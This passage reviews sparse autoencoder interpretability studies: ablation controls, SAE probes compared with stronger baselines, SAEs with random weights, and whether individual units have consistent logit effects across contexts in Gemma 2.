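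Ablating random units is an easy baseline to beat in an SAE because few units are active on any one input. If 100 of the 16,384 units are active, a random set of 16 contains an active one less than a tenth of the time, and ablating a set with no active units has no effect. A fairer control draws random units that are about as active as the chosen ones.

It is also unclear what the shared units encode. In a test on 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that 70 to 74 of the 86 changes were on true statements. The accuracy figures also imply that most of the model's original "True" answers were on false statements, so the ablation changed a far larger share of the "True" answers on true statements than on false ones. We would expect this if the units encode whether a statement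 is true. But a constant push towards "False" could have the same effect if the model had been less sure of its answers to true statements, which it had been told to deny. Comparing the average change in M for true and false statements would help distinguish these explanations.

Adding units to the group didn't always strengthen the effect. Ablating 96 shared units changed 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked units pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that all these results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one main task.

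### Probes on SAE codes

An SAE code can't contain more information about a feature than the activation it comes from. But the code might make the feature easier for a probe to learn, if a few units represent it cleanly and the probe can ignore the rest. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, describes a test of this idea on 113 two-class data sets. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 units whose average values differed most between the classes. The baselines, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the original activations.

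One study measured what SAE probes add in practice by choosing the best competing method for each data set on validation data, recording its test score, and then repeating the process with SAE probes among the candidates. SAE probes were expected to do worse with plenty of balanced data, and they did. The study then tested four harder conditions: as few as two training examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. SAE probes gave no advantage in any of them.

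Several promising results shrank or disappeared against stronger baselines. Taking each SAE unit's maximum over all the tokens of a text raised the share of data sets on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. The baselines used only the last token, and when one of them could also combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. In another case, SAE units revealed that the AI-written texts in a data set ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. Ordinary probes could reveal this too, although finding it with the SAE took less work.

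People disagree about whether this counts against SAEs. One reader of Subhash and Josh objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse, because Subhash and Josh used the same layer for every task and a concept might depend on many units at that layer. Marks, discussing a similar negative result on an online forum, argued that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few meaningful concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. A researcher behind that result replied that a clear gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones still suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept. Marks would accept an experiment in which people use their understanding of the units to decide which ones a classifier may use.

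Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but Subhash and Josh note that they don't consistently do better on most of SAEBench's practical tasks. A more basic check is to compare a trained SAE with one whose weights are partly random, as one would compare a trained encoder with an untrained one. Hoang and colleagues report that in 2026 Korznikov and colleagues froze encoders or decoders at their random starting values and found that these SAEs performed comparably to fully trained ones on probing and editing. Good scores on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful units.

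### Whether a unit has the same effect in every context

Steering with a fixed vector works best if the unit affects the output in the same way whatever the prompt. Hoang and colleagues tested this in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 units. They removed a unit in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and each time recorded the change in the logits of all the words. Their main measure of consistency is the cosine similarity between these changes, averaged over all pairs of contexts. The average is 1 if all the changes point the same way. If two changes point one way and a third points the opposite way, the similarities are 1, −1 and −1, which average to −1/3.

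The largest group of units came from a task about which country a city is in. The table shows how many units in this group with at least eight usable contexts had one consistent direction, and how many had a looser pattern, usually spread over a few directions.

| SAE type | Units tested | One consistent direction | Looser low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
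| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Hoang and colleagues also selected units that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or looking up a label defined there. Of 239 such selections, only three had one consistent direction. The model still used these units. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine random units with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

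A unit that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits can change direction while its function stays the same. A more sensible test for such a unit is whether removing it lowers the logit of the correct answer in each context. The unit could help explain the model's behaviour even if it is useless for steering the model towards a fixed word.

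How rare consistent directions are depends partly on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, and 62% of the ReLU units in the table fitted none of their patterns. They also removed units instead of amplifying them. Steering often raises a unit far above its normal value, which might make its effects more or less uniform across prompts. Repeating the measurement at the intended steering strength would show how uniform the effects are for a particular unit.
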